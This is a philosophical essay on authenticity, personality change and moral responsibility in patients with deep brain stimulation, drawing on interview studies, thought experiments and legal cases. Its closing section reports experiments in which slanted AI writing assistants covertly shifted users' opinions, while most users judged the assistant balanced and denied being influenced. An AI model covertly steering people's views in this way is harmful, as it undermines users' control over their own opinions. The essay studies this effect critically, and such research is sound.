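Mr. B. came to love Johnny Cash's music under stimulation and ignored it whenever the current stopped. A change in values is more serious than a change in taste. Imagine Clara, who has Parkinson's disease and has put her family and a local food bank first for thirty years. Months after clinicians switch on her stimulator, she says those years were wasted, leaves the food bank and plans to travel alone. She is competent and not manic, and she can explain why she changed her mind. When the device is off, her plans appal her.

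| Account | Mr. B.'s new taste is his own if | Clara's new values are her own if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed true self | It expresses a nature that his illness had hidden | Her devotion to others never reflected her deepest nature |
| Self-creation | He reflects on it and embraces it | She reflects on them and embraces them |
| Narrative | It fits a credible story of his life | They fit a credible story of her life |
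| True self at a time | It fits what he values now | They fit whatever else she values now |
| Values that cohere over time | It is compatible with his settled values | Values that she held before, and still holds, give her a reason for the change |

Many people believe they have a fixed true self to discover, and Mr. B. seems to be one of them. He took part, under the name Adrian, in *Becoming more oneself*, an interview study by Sanneke de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017). He said he was arriving at "that natural Adrian", partly because he and others now saw his father's habits in him. But his obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) began when he was 13, so nobody knows what he would have been like at 60 without it. The idea of a true self is just as hard to apply to Clara. Observers could disagree about whether the current revealed her true self or hid it, and no test would show who was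 right.

The self-creation view avoids this problem by making authenticity depend on what the person endorses. In David DeGrazia's version, which Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) set out in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, a project of changing oneself must be honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because she prefers it, identifies with that preference, and did not come to identify with it mainly through influences that she would find alienating on careful reflection. Mr. B. probably meets this standard, but Clara's case is harder because she might accept the current's influence when it is on and find it alienating when it is off. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object more generally that this view gives little help to people who wonder which desires are really theirs, because they want to know that before deciding which ones to endorse.

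Marya Schechtman's narrative account holds that people create their identities through the stories they tell about their lives. A story counts only if the person can explain how the parts of her life connect and the story fits basic facts about the world. A sudden change caused by a device can disrupt the story because it did not develop from anything the person thought or did. Schechtman suggests that patients can repair the story by remembering that they chose the treatment.

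Baylis (2011), in *I Am Who I Am*, adds that other people help to shape these stories, and calls the claim that stimulation threatens identity "either false, misdirected or trivially true". It is false because identities always develop, misdirected because discrimination against disabled people does the real damage, and trivially true if every dramatic event in a life counts as a threat. Baylis makes an exception for cases such as pathological gambling, if stimulation leaves a person unable to contribute meaningfully to her own story.

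Narrative accounts are too easy to satisfy. Clara could say that she had finally stopped letting others exploit her, or that the current had made her selfish, and both stories would fit the facts. De Haan and colleagues warn that if any change can become part of the patient's story, clinicians may help her get used to a side effect when they should be adjusting the device.

Nyholm and O'Neill, in *Deep brain stimulation, continuity over time, and the true self*, argue that continuity is too narrow a concern. Someone who has had severe OCD for decades would best preserve the continuity of her life story by keeping her compulsions, but her real self might be better off without them. They therefore ask to what degree a person expresses her true self at a given time. This explains well why a recovery that breaks with the past can feel like a return to oneself. But Clara has one set of values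 with the device on and another with it off, and if only her values at the time count, she will approve of whichever set she has.

Pugh and colleagues try to solve this by looking at how a person's values fit together over time. On their account, the true self consists of values and rational beliefs that cohere, and a change is authentic if the person can make sense of it through values she keeps throughout. They compare such a change to rebuilding a raft at sea one piece at a time. Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, changes completely, but the ghosts persuade him by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already wanted to avoid.

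They also distinguish traits from values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual under stimulation and insisted that his partner satisfy him. Afterwards he returned to normal and realised that he had been unable to control urges he did not want. The urges were foreign to him, but he could still judge by his own values whether the treatment was worth it. Apathy, another possible effect, is worse in this respect, because a patient who no longer cares about anything may not care about the apathy either, and so may want to continue the treatment.

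Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash's music is closer to a trait than to a value, and he likes having it, so this account gives little reason to deny that it is his own. Clara's new values would count as her own only if something she already cared about supported them. Her consent to surgery is not enough, since she agreed to it to improve her movement. A patient who has treatment for an eating disorder in order to care less about her weight has a stronger claim that the change is her own, because she wanted it.

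This account is the most useful of the five for a clinician, who can ask Clara for her reasons and compare them with what she used to say. But it seems to imply that a sudden religious conversion is not the convert's own if nothing in their earlier values explains it, although many people would accept the conversion as genuine. The account may also be too lenient, because a resourceful person can nearly always find some earlier value to cite. Clara might say that she had always valued honesty and was now being honest about what she wanted.

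### Anorexia and long-held values

A value can last for decades, fit everything else a person cares about and still seem alien to her. Anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people restrict their eating and place extreme value on low weight, is the standard example. Suppose a woman has had it since she was 14. By 35 she has chosen her friends, her job and her daily routine to suit it. Her other values now strongly support her wish to be thin, partly because the illness shaped them too.

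Jacinta Tan and colleagues regard a wish as inauthentic when it is part of anorexia. This gives doctors a clear rule, but it overrides patients who say that anorexia is part of who they are. Erler and Hope found that some people with mental disorders think only their well self is authentic, others think the disorder belongs to them, and others think they have two equally authentic selves.

Pugh and colleagues accept that a long-term patient might hold the values of anorexia authentically, but they think a clinician should not just take her word for it. The clinician should ask why she wants to be thin, whether her reasons have any basis in reality, and how the wish fits with her other beliefs. Her answers may reveal a conflict, for instance if she also wants children and knows that her weight is preventing her from having them. She then has a reason of her own to regard the wish to be thin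 as alien, however long she has had it.

If she really has two complete and opposed sets of values, she cannot use coherence to choose between them, because any value she used to decide would belong to one of the sets. Pugh and colleagues admit that they have no easy answer. In earlier work, they proposed that patients with stimulators reflect on their moods and behaviour on and off stimulation, and see over time which they embrace. This could help a patient who wavers, but not one who is equally sure of herself in both states.

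### Patients' own accounts

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 OCD patients between six months and seven and a half years after their operations. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself overall. The researchers chose patients for the variety of their experiences, so these figures don't show how common each experience is.

Some of the changes were abrupt. In *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, an earlier study of 14 people by the same group, one patient said when the stimulation was switched on, "Before there was just fear, now I am back again." Other patients found particular effects foreign. One woman's sex drive rose so much that it felt as if it belonged to someone standing next to her, until her therapist changed the settings and she felt like herself again.

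A person can dislike a change in herself and still recognise it as her own. After treatment for OCD, "Janet" spoke her mind, lost friends and took less interest in other people. She disliked these changes and at first asked whether this was still her. But she concluded that she was now closer to who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. A clinician who asked only whether she was pleased with the changes would not have learned that she recognised herself in them.

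Most participants had wondered how to tell which changes were really theirs. Nine compared themselves with how they were before the illness. Some relied on relatives' memories, and one went by whether she felt good about the change. None of these methods is reliable. People who fell ill as children have no healthy adult self to compare with, and partners may have met them when they were already ill. Mr. B. thought he had become the man he would have been without OCD. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but she said he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers and did not notice when he annoyed people.

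Patients with Parkinson's disease describe more estrangement. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 patients in Australia for *I Miss Being Me*. Eight reported some self-estrangement, often only occasionally. One woman, who had developed mania and attempted suicide, said she could no longer be "the real me". Her children told her they did not recognise her, and her family said they grieved for the person she had been.

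Gilbert and colleagues call this *deteriorative* estrangement, which goes with a loss of control. More patients described a *restorative* kind, in which they regained abilities but misjudged them. A 54-year-old woman felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. Another patient set off on a walk of several days to reach her husband while clinicians were still calibrating her device. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she said. She knew someone had turned up the stimulation that day, so she expected the problem could be fixed.

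Four patients had felt that Parkinson's did not intrude on their lives. None of them reported estrangement, compared with eight of the other 13. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the more alienated patients felt by their illness, the more estranged they felt after surgery. The sample is too small to support much, since there is about a one in 19 chance that none of the four would report estrangement even if the two feelings were unrelated. The patients also described their earlier attitudes from memory, one to six years after surgery.

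The contrast between the two illnesses may come partly from what patients want. People with OCD seek treatment to think and feel differently. People with Parkinson's mainly want to move better, so a change of character is more likely to seem like an intrusion to them.

### How common the changes are

In 2018, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen accused neuroethicists of building a large debate on very little evidence. According to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018), Gilbert's team found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or related features. The eight studies of such changes had no control groups, so a patient might have seemed different because recovery had disrupted her social life, or because her other symptoms had been hiding a psychiatric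 problem.

Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes are relatively rare and that better figures are needed. But they doubt that the controlled trials Gilbert's group called for could always show whether the current causes a change directly or by relieving the illness. Comparing patients on and off stimulation would help only if the results followed certain patterns.

| With stimulation on | With stimulation off | What it suggests |
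|---|---|---|
| Personality changes, symptoms do not improve | The change is absent | The current causes the change directly |
| Symptoms improve, personality does not change | No change | Relief from symptoms need not change personality |
| Symptoms improve and personality changes | The change is absent | Either explanation is possible |

Mr. B. fits the last row. To separate the explanations, researchers would need similar patients who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such patients are hard to find because doctors usually offer stimulation only after other treatments have failed.

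Pugh and colleagues add that a change matters morally whatever caused it. They are right that the distress matters regardless, but the cause still affects what a clinician should do. Adjusting the settings may remove a side effect, as it did for the woman whose sex drive had increased. But when clinicians tried other settings for Mr. B., his compulsions came back immediately, so he and his wife had to choose between his illness and the strain on their marriage.

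Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argue in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, their 2020 reply to critics, that ethicists who spread unfounded fears bear responsibility if those fears lead patients to delay or refuse treatment. They still call unintended changes a critical ethical concern and want more reliable ways to measure them. Bluhm, Cabrera and McKenzie, in *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*, think the focus on threats to identity is too narrow. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* rejects the phrase "personality changes" for OCD patients, arguing that treatment lets the self emerge and develop.

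The wording of the question also affects the figures. De Haan and colleagues found that when asked "Have you changed as a person?", one patient could say yes because she had become who she really was, and another could say no for the same reason. Results also vary widely between studies of Parkinson's patients. In one, 19 of 29 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. In another, 6 of 27 said their personality had changed, while 10 caregivers (43.5%) said that the patient's had. These figures do not contradict the view that harmful personality change is rare, because feeling unfamiliar to oneself is a much broader complaint. But a prospective patient would learn very little from a single percentage for "personality change".

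### Whose values decide

Caregivers' verdicts also raise the suspicion that people judge someone's true self by their own values. Psychologists have found that people tend to see good qualities, especially moral ones, as part of the true self, both their own and other people's. Most readers easily accept that Scrooge's new preferences are his own because he becomes generous. If a generous man turned into a miser after a night of visions, few people would say that he had become his true self.

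Nyholm and O'Neill accept that observers' values influence these judgments. For a patient whose values are unstable, they suggest using the range of values that people widely regard as reasonable. If one of her outlooks falls inside that range and the other well outside it, the first is more likely to express her true self. In their 2017 paper, Pugh and colleagues object that authenticity matters because it makes a life one's own, so other people's values are a strange measure of it. With this approach, a doctor could override a patient for her own good and claim to be respecting her real wishes. Nyholm and O'Neill's reply, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections*, agrees with Pugh and colleagues that the true self is partly given and partly chosen. This agreement alone does not answer the charge of paternalism.

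A clinician could check her own bias by reversing the case. Suppose Clara had always lived for herself, and stimulation had made her devoted to her family and the food bank. If the clinician would then call the new values authentic, with everything else the same, she is judging which life is better. Pugh and colleagues' account is less open to this bias because it starts from what Clara herself has cared about, but the bias can still enter when someone decides which of Clara's beliefs are rational.

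### Whether inauthenticity excuses

People sometimes excuse an act by saying that the person was not herself. This can mean that the act did not express her values or that she could not control it, and only the lack of control is a good excuse on its own.

Suppose Daniel has despised his neighbour for twenty years and has always thought the man deserved a beating, but fear of the police has held him back. A clinician raises Daniel's stimulation, and that evening, when the neighbour insults him, he decides to hit the man and does. He would have made the same choice with a police officer standing beside him. Once calm, he says he has no regrets. The choice was authentic by almost any of the five accounts, but Daniel had lost the ability to hold back. If he could not have foreseen this loss, it would be unfair to blame him for the blow as if he could have stopped himself, though the neighbour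 may still resent what Daniel thinks of him.

Martin, by contrast, has been honest and indifferent to money all his life. Under stimulation he develops a love of luxury that his earlier values don't explain, and he plans for weeks to steal from his employer. He knows that stealing is wrong, waits until the auditor has left, and would give up the plan if he expected to be caught. On Pugh and colleagues' account, the value he acts on is not his own. But he is in control of what he does, and a man who had acquired the same love of luxury from new friends would have no excuse.

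A defender of the true self could reply that blame is a response to what an act reveals about someone, and that Martin's theft reveals only what the current did to him. That may be a reason for his friends to think no worse of the man they knew, but it does not explain why he should be excused for doing something he knew was wrong and could have refused to do. It may still matter that a device gave him the desire, but that question concerns the desire's origin rather than its fit with his other values.

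Mr. B. can also be judged without a theory of the true self. His love of Cash did not seem to be a compulsion, so if he had stolen one of the CDs, it would have been a poor defence that his taste came and went with the current. The 70-year-old man's urges were both foreign to him and beyond his control, but it is the lack of control that excuses him. If the urges had been just as foreign but easy to resist, his partner could fairly have expected him to resist them.

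## When a person is morally responsible for a device-influenced act

Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge for moral responsibility. Martin stole from his employer after stimulation gave him a love of luxury. He had both control and knowledge, so any excuse must lie in how he came to want the money.

Daniel had lost control when he hit his neighbour on the evening after a clinician raised his stimulation. Ignorance can also excuse a person. *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics* (Brown, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional financial adviser, Janet Parsons, who has Parkinson's disease and adjusts her own stimulation by thought. In one scenario, her clinician accidentally lowers the maximum current of her implant. While pouring coffee for her husband, Parsons starts to shake, calls for more current but does not get it, and burns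 his hand. Brown and colleagues conclude that she has done nothing wrong, because she had no reason to suspect the fault. If the clinician had told her about the new limit and she had forgotten it, ignorance would be a much weaker excuse.

### Guidance control

Porter and colleagues assume that a responsible person must have been able to choose otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a thought experiment against this requirement. *Agency and intervention* (Roskies, 2015) describes a version in which a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and will intervene if he is about to make a choice the neuroscientist dislikes. The man happens to choose what the neuroscientist wants, so the neuroscientist does nothing. The man could not have chosen otherwise, but most people still hold him responsible because the choice came from his own thinking. A closed-loop stimulator that happens not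 to fire while its user makes a decision is like this neuroscientist.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea into a theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an act only if she has *guidance control* over it, a term they use more broadly than Steinert and colleagues do. She has guidance control if the act comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. The mechanism is whatever process actually led to the act, such as deliberation or habit.

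To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, an investigator keeps it as it was and imagines that the person had a good reason to act differently. The person must be able to recognise such reasons in a pattern that others can understand, so a thief who would give up if she saw one guard, but not if she saw two, fails this part of the test. The person must also be able to act on reasons. For this part, Fischer and Ravizza require only that at least one good reason would have led her to act differently, because they think someone who can act on one such reason can act on any.

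The second part of the test is harsh on Daniel, since few people would say that he was in control of himself. He passes it if a gun pointed at him would have stopped him from hitting his neighbour, even though a police officer's presence would not have.

A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She learns that her choices affect other people, and comes to accept that they may fairly praise or blame her for them. A stimulator can change how someone deliberates on the day a clinician switches it on, before she has had time to take responsibility for the new mechanism. She has probably taken responsibility for it after a year of making decisions in the new way and taking credit for the good ones.

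### Where the mechanism ends

In another version of the neuroscientist story, Roskies imagines that damage to a circuit in the man's brain prevents his decisions from producing action. The neuroscientist detects the signal on one side of the damage and sends a pulse to the other side. Roskies thinks this restores the man's agency and does not reduce his responsibility. Glannon likewise holds that it does not matter in principle whether a natural or an artificial system does such work, as long as it connects properly to the rest of the brain.

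The verdict on an act can depend on whether the device counts as part of the mechanism.

| Person | Mechanism without the device | Mechanism with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Man with the damaged circuit | Does not respond to reasons, because his decisions lead to no action | Responds, because he does what he decides to do |
| Daniel | Responds, because fear of the police would have held him back | Barely responds, because a police officer would not have stopped him |

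Including the device gives the more plausible verdict in both cases, which is that the first man is responsible for what he does and Daniel has at least a partial excuse.

When a device is adaptive, whether a person has an excuse can depend on how the same facts are described. Suppose that Daniel's stimulator increases its current when it detects a certain brain rhythm, and that the sight of a police officer would have kept this rhythm low. If an investigator assumes that the strong current flowing when he threw the punch would have stayed the same, an officer would have made no difference, and Daniel has an excuse. If she assumes only that the device would have followed the same rule for setting the current, an officer would have prevented the punch, and he has no excuse. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for deciding when two mechanisms are the same, and rely on intuition. The first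 description seems fairer to Daniel, because he had to resist the urge with the current that was actually flowing and had no say in the device's rule.

The boundary is also unclear for the doctor and her AI software. Her review of the scans on her screen responded to reasons, since she would have chosen another treatment if she had seen the missing scan. A mechanism that includes the filter could not respond to that scan, because the filter would have removed it every time. The boundary matters less here, because her ignorance of the missing scan may excuse her wherever the boundary is drawn.

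Roskies tries to avoid the boundary problem by judging an intervention as she would a disease, by its effects on the person's capacities. She asks, among other things, whether the person acts for reasons, forms beliefs rationally and can inhibit a response. But she also asks whether the agent formed the intention in the normal way or the intervention "brutely caused" it. To answer that, an investigator has to decide what is normal for a brain with a device in it, so the boundary problem remains.

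### The manipulation argument

Martin's possible excuse concerns his past, and philosophers have tested whether the past matters with a more extreme case. Jane has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anaesthetic, a neurosurgeon secretly implants new desires in her, along with approval of those desires. She wakes up a miser, thinks her old generosity was misguided, and wholeheartedly refuses to help the needy. The argument runs as follows:

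1. Jane is not fully responsible for her miserly acts after the operation.
2. An ordinary miser is fully responsible for similar acts.
3. When Jane acts, she reasons as well as the ordinary miser, knows as much, has as much self-control, and endorses her desires as firmly.
4. If responsibility depended only on a person's state at the time of the act, Jane and the miser would therefore be equally responsible.
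5. So responsibility also depends on the past.

Frankfurt rejects the first premise. On his structural theory, responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together when she acts. An unwilling addict takes a drug because of a desire he does not want to act on, while a willing addict is glad to have the desire that moves him. Jane resembles the willing addict. Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the choices that follow from it. One reason to agree with him is that nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that first shape their character, so if unchosen origins were an excuse, they would excuse everyone.

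That position is harder to accept when the act is worse. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, describes Beth, an extremely kind person who wakes up with values that a surgeon has copied from a remorseless killer. She is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, correctly judges that the desire fits her other values, and kills him. If only her state at the time of the act matters, she is as much to blame as the killer would have been.

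Jane would still seem less responsible than an ordinary miser if a strange electromagnetic field had changed her in the same way and there were no surgeon to blame. This counts against one possible defense of the structural theory, that people judge Beth and Jane leniently because they are focused on blaming the surgeon.

Nobody can yet implant a whole system of values. A hacker taking over someone's stimulator is more realistic. In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) expect this to be possible soon. The hacker might change the user's moods or motivation, but would have far less precise control than Jane's surgeon.

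### Which past matters

Sharp and Wasserman apply the argument to brain stimulation in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility* (2016). On their historical view, a person is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she is competent and would not feel alienated from the trait after careful, undistorted reflection on how she got it. She must be able to see the trait as part of an acceptable story of her life, though she need not ever actually reflect on it. If Jane would reject her miserliness on learning about the surgeon, she is not fully responsible for acting on it.

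Sharp and Wasserman give two rules of thumb for real patients. A patient is more likely to feel alienated from a change when she reflects on it if the change was abrupt or if she did not knowingly accept the risk of it. Both factors are evidence about how she would react, but neither directly reduces her responsibility.

A cleverer surgeon could also make Jane unable to reject her new values whatever she learned. Sharp and Wasserman reply that Jane would then have lost the capacity for critical reflection and would no longer be competent. De Marco answers with the subtler case of Sadie, whose surgeon only weakens her dislike of having her values changed in this way. Sadie might resent the surgeon and could still reject her miserliness, but on reflection she would not feel alienated from it. She passes Sharp and Wasserman's test, yet she seems no more responsible than Jane.

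De Marco concludes that the relevant fact about the past is whether the change bypassed the person's control over her own mental life. People can normally assess their values, strengthen or weaken their desires, and resist feelings that conflict with their judgment. The surgeon gave Sadie new values without engaging any of these abilities. If she had known about the operation and agreed to it, the change would not have fully bypassed her control. Lack of consent can therefore reduce her responsibility directly, and isn't just evidence about how she would feel later. De Marco also suggests that a person can regain full responsibility by examining the new values in light of the old ones and then accepting them.

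Sharp and Wasserman object that views of this kind ignore what the person herself values. De Marco replies that they do take into account the values she had *before* the change, which she would have used to judge it, given the chance. This reply works well for Sadie's case, because her values after the operation are partly the surgeon's work.

Bypassing cannot always be an excuse, because people acquire many ordinary desires without exercising rational control. De Marco therefore draws on a narrower condition from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Roughly, it excuses a person for an act if four things are true. The act comes from values that she very recently acquired through bypassing. Her earlier values would have kept her from even wanting to do it. She was as responsible for those earlier values as anyone can be. And she could not have done otherwise, or could have done so only because of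 other implanted values.

Martin probably does not meet this condition. His honesty would once have kept him from wanting to steal, but he still knew that stealing was wrong and could have held back for that reason. But Mele intended the condition only for extreme cases, so failing to meet it does not make Martin fully to blame. He agreed to an operation to help him move, but he did not agree to acquire a love of luxury. He spent weeks planning the theft, but that is not the same as asking whether luxury was worth wanting. De Marco's view therefore suggests that he is less to blame, but does not determine by how much.

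The dispute matters less for most patients than for Jane. Roskies finds that the reported side effects of stimulation tend to make beliefs, desires or moods rigid and hard to integrate with the rest of a person's mind. Someone who is manic or acting on a compulsion usually has less control at the time of the act, and even a theory based only on the person's state at that time can treat reduced control as an excuse.

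### "My brain implant made me do it"

In "Did my brain implant make me do it?", Klaming and Haselager discuss a man with Tourette's syndrome whose behaviour changed dramatically when his brain stimulation was increased. He crouched in a corner, spoke in a childish voice, and kicked at anyone who came near because he feared they would throw him into the basement. When the stimulation was reduced, he behaved normally again. He could not recall exactly what had happened, but said that bad childhood memories had overwhelmed him.

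Klaming and Haselager describe this as an alternate identity state. Roskies points out that it could equally be a case of irrational beliefs caused by the current, since the man seems to have thought he was a child in danger. If he had injured a nurse, he would have an excuse under her description, because he would have believed he was defending himself. No one would need to decide whether he was still the same person.

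Scientific American's *It's Not My Fault, My Brain Implant Made Me Do It* imagines a driver, Ms. Q, who feels a sudden urge to swerve and hits a crowded bus stop while her implant is malfunctioning. She says she did not see the bus stop. The claim that the implant "made" her do it could cover different cases. If the urge was irresistible, she lacked control. If she could have resisted it but sincerely saw an empty space, she did not know what she would hit, though she may still be to blame for swerving. If she saw the people and could have resisted, the urge was only a temptation, which might reduce her punishment but would not clear her. A record of the malfunction would not show which of these had happened.

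*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a real case that is similarly difficult to interpret. Two days after his operation, a 64-year-old man attacked hospital staff and his family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and they eventually controlled his symptoms with an antipsychotic drug. The correlation is good evidence that the stimulation contributed to his behaviour, but it does not prove that he could not have stopped himself. The items he tried to steal do suggest a compulsion more than a plan.

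### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone who lacks control when she causes harm may still be to blame if she freely put herself in that position. In another episode of Brown and colleagues' story, Parsons is driving her noisy grandchildren. The stimulation that steadies her hands also impairs her speech, so she turns it down to scold them. She then sees debris in the road, but the device needs several seconds to restore the current. She hits the debris and swerves into another car, breaking its driver's leg.

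By the time she saw the debris, Parsons could not steer properly. Her blame rests on her earlier decision to turn down the current while driving, much as a drunk driver's blame rests on the decision to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing*, and it applies only if she made the earlier choice freely and could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm it might cause. Parsons had practised with the device for weeks, so she should have known how slowly it responded.

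Slower changes are harder to trace. At work, Parsons keeps her stimulation high so that she can type and hide her tremor. Over time she becomes boastful, resents criticism and makes risky trades. She is hypomanic but sees nothing wrong. Suppose one trade wipes out a client's savings, and by then she can no longer take a warning seriously. How much she is to blame depends on how she got into that state.

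Perhaps nobody told her that stimulation could affect her judgment. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* reproduces a list of specific risks from a 2013 Cambridge University Hospitals consent form. The list includes jerky movements, anxiety, weight gain and depression, but not mania or impulsive behaviour. A patient who relied on it would have had little reason to fear reckless trading. Choosing a high setting would then have been sensible given what she knew, and the loss could not be traced to any fault of hers.

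Her doctors would have less excuse for not knowing. According to *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, 67% of centres in a Parkinson's research network reported new impulse control disorders after stimulation surgery, although only 13% consistently used formal tools to assess them. Specialists therefore had reason to mention the risk, even though a percentage of centres does not show that the risk to any one patient is high.

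Now suppose that her clinician warned her before she first took the device home, and that she later ignored friends who said she had changed. By then she may have been too hypomanic to listen, so it may be wrong to blame her for ignoring them. Tracing requires a moment when she both knew the risk and could act on it. She had one when the clinician warned her, because she could have asked a colleague then to check her trades. If she thinks clearly when she lowers the current at home, she can also reconsider each evening, unlike the man in Leentjens's report, whose stimulator ran continuously. But Brown and colleagues worry that stimulation could make a user want to keep it on almost all the time, which might remove those chances.

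In the third version, Parsons knows that a high setting makes her feel invincible and raises it because she enjoys the feeling. Of the three versions, this is the most like getting drunk. If she was thinking clearly when she raised the current and knew that a high setting made her careless with money, she is to blame for the client's loss.

But suppose the extra current led her to attack a colleague instead, and she had foreseen that her judgment would suffer but had no reason to expect violence. A reasonable middle position is that tracing makes her blameworthy only for the kinds of harm she should have expected. She would then not be to blame for the attack, though she could still be criticised for raising the current. If tracing required only a vague expectation that something might go wrong, she would be to blame for almost anything she did in that state, whereas if it required her to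 have foreseen this particular attack, hardly anyone would ever be to blame for what they do after a reckless choice. A device that keeps learning makes even the kinds of harm difficult to foresee.

Tracing also requires an earlier *choice*, and Brown and colleagues describe a case in which there might not be one. With practice, Parsons might control her implant by reflex, so that merely wanting to speak to her grandchildren lowered the current. She could hardly be blamed for the urge. But if she knew this could happen, she could be blamed for driving with noisy children in the car.

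### The excuse in court

No court seems to have ruled on deep brain stimulation as an excuse, although an unreported case may exist. The Scientific American essay treats it as a defence that courts may soon hear, and Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2021), in *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks*, discuss it as a strategy defendants might adopt. Richter quotes a description of the man in Leentjens's report as "not legally accountable" while manic, but this concerned his competence to consent to treatment, not his responsibility for anything he had done.

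The closest case involved a drug. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Neuroscience Determining Criminal Case Outcomes* reports that in 2011 a jury in the Tasmanian Supreme Court convicted a former member of parliament of unlawful sexual intercourse with a young person, though he insisted he had thought the girl was 18. A neurologist and a forensic psychologist testified that his Parkinson's medication had made him hypersexual, and he received a suspended sentence. This evidence seems to have reduced his punishment without removing his guilt. A court might treat a stimulator the same way, but one sentencing decision about a drug is weak evidence of that.

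Such evidence can also backfire. PBS notes that diminished capacity sometimes leads to harsher punishment, perhaps because a judge fears that someone who cannot control himself will offend again. That fear should carry less weight if clinicians can remove the cause by changing a setting. Zawadzki (2023), in *Is punishment backward?*, favours forward-looking measures for patients with stimulators over punishment based on what they deserve. For Parsons, that could mean a limit on how high she can set her device, whether or not she was to blame for the trade.

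## Judgments formed with AI assistants

Most people who think with a machine have no implant; they ask an AI assistant a question, read its answer and decide. The clinical cases raise two worries about judgments formed this way. A person's choice might depend on the machine, as Mr. B.'s taste in music depended on the current. The person might also sincerely explain the choice with reasons that played no part in it, as the man who pointed to the shovel did.

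### How far the analogy goes

Unlike a brain stimulator, an assistant gives its user reasons she can assess, but this difference matters only if she assesses them. If she accepts a recommendation because it is well written, the assistant has influenced her without engaging her judgment, which is much closer to what a stimulator does.

An assistant can also push all its users towards the same answer, and the people who write its instructions can choose that answer. A stimulator's current, by contrast, carries no information about the question its user is deciding. If it lowers a patient's decision threshold, the patient will make more mistakes, but the lower threshold does not favour one answer over the other.

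Assistants usually leave a better record than stimulators, too, though no log shows what the user thought.

The comparison with split-brain patients is also imperfect. The man with the shovel could not have named the real cause of his choice, whereas someone who uses an assistant sees all of its advice. She may still not know how much the advice affected her.

Studies of AI advice measure several different things, and measuring one may provide no evidence about the others. *Agreement* is how often a person's answer matches the assistant's. *Causal influence* is how much her answer would change if the advice changed. *Awareness* is whether she notices that influence. *Loss of independent skill* is a decline in what she can do without the assistant.

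### Opinions that shift during writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, tested whether a writing assistant could change its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short statement on whether social media is good or bad for society. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model set up to argue for one side. All participants then gave their own views in a survey. The assistant swayed its users, and most did not notice that it was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said the process feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

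In 2026, members of the same team published a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could insert them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position afterwards than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

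These comparisons measure causal influence. Writing with the assistant seems to have had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves, since the list of arguments did not work as well. However, people may have skimmed the list, whereas suggestions that appeared as they typed were hard to ignore. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons for the effect, which the experiments could not separate. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. The second possibility resembles choice blindness.

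About 30% of participants inserted none of the suggested text, but their opinions also shifted. An investigator who had only a log of accepted suggestions would conclude that the assistant had contributed nothing to these participants' essays, so the investigator would also need a record of the suggestions it displayed.

Weeks before the writing task in the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw slanted suggestions shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not shift. Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers told some users about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, but Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete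 doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

That failure may mean that users could not resist an influence they would have rejected, or that they decided the arguments were good regardless of their source. They lost some control over their own opinions only in the first case. The study measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may have faded.

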